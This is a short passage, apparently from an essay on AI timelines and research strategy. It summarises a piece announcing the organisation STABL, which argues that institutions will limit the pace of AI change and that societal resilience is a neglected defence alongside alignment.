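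Other researchers doubt that the deadline is so close. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces the research organisation STABL, accepts that AI will transform society but expects people and institutions to limit the pace of change more than the technology does. It favours a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and considers society's resilience the most neglected. If that is right, the 10 percent row of the table is more accurate than the 50 percent row, and an agenda that needs five years is still worth starting.
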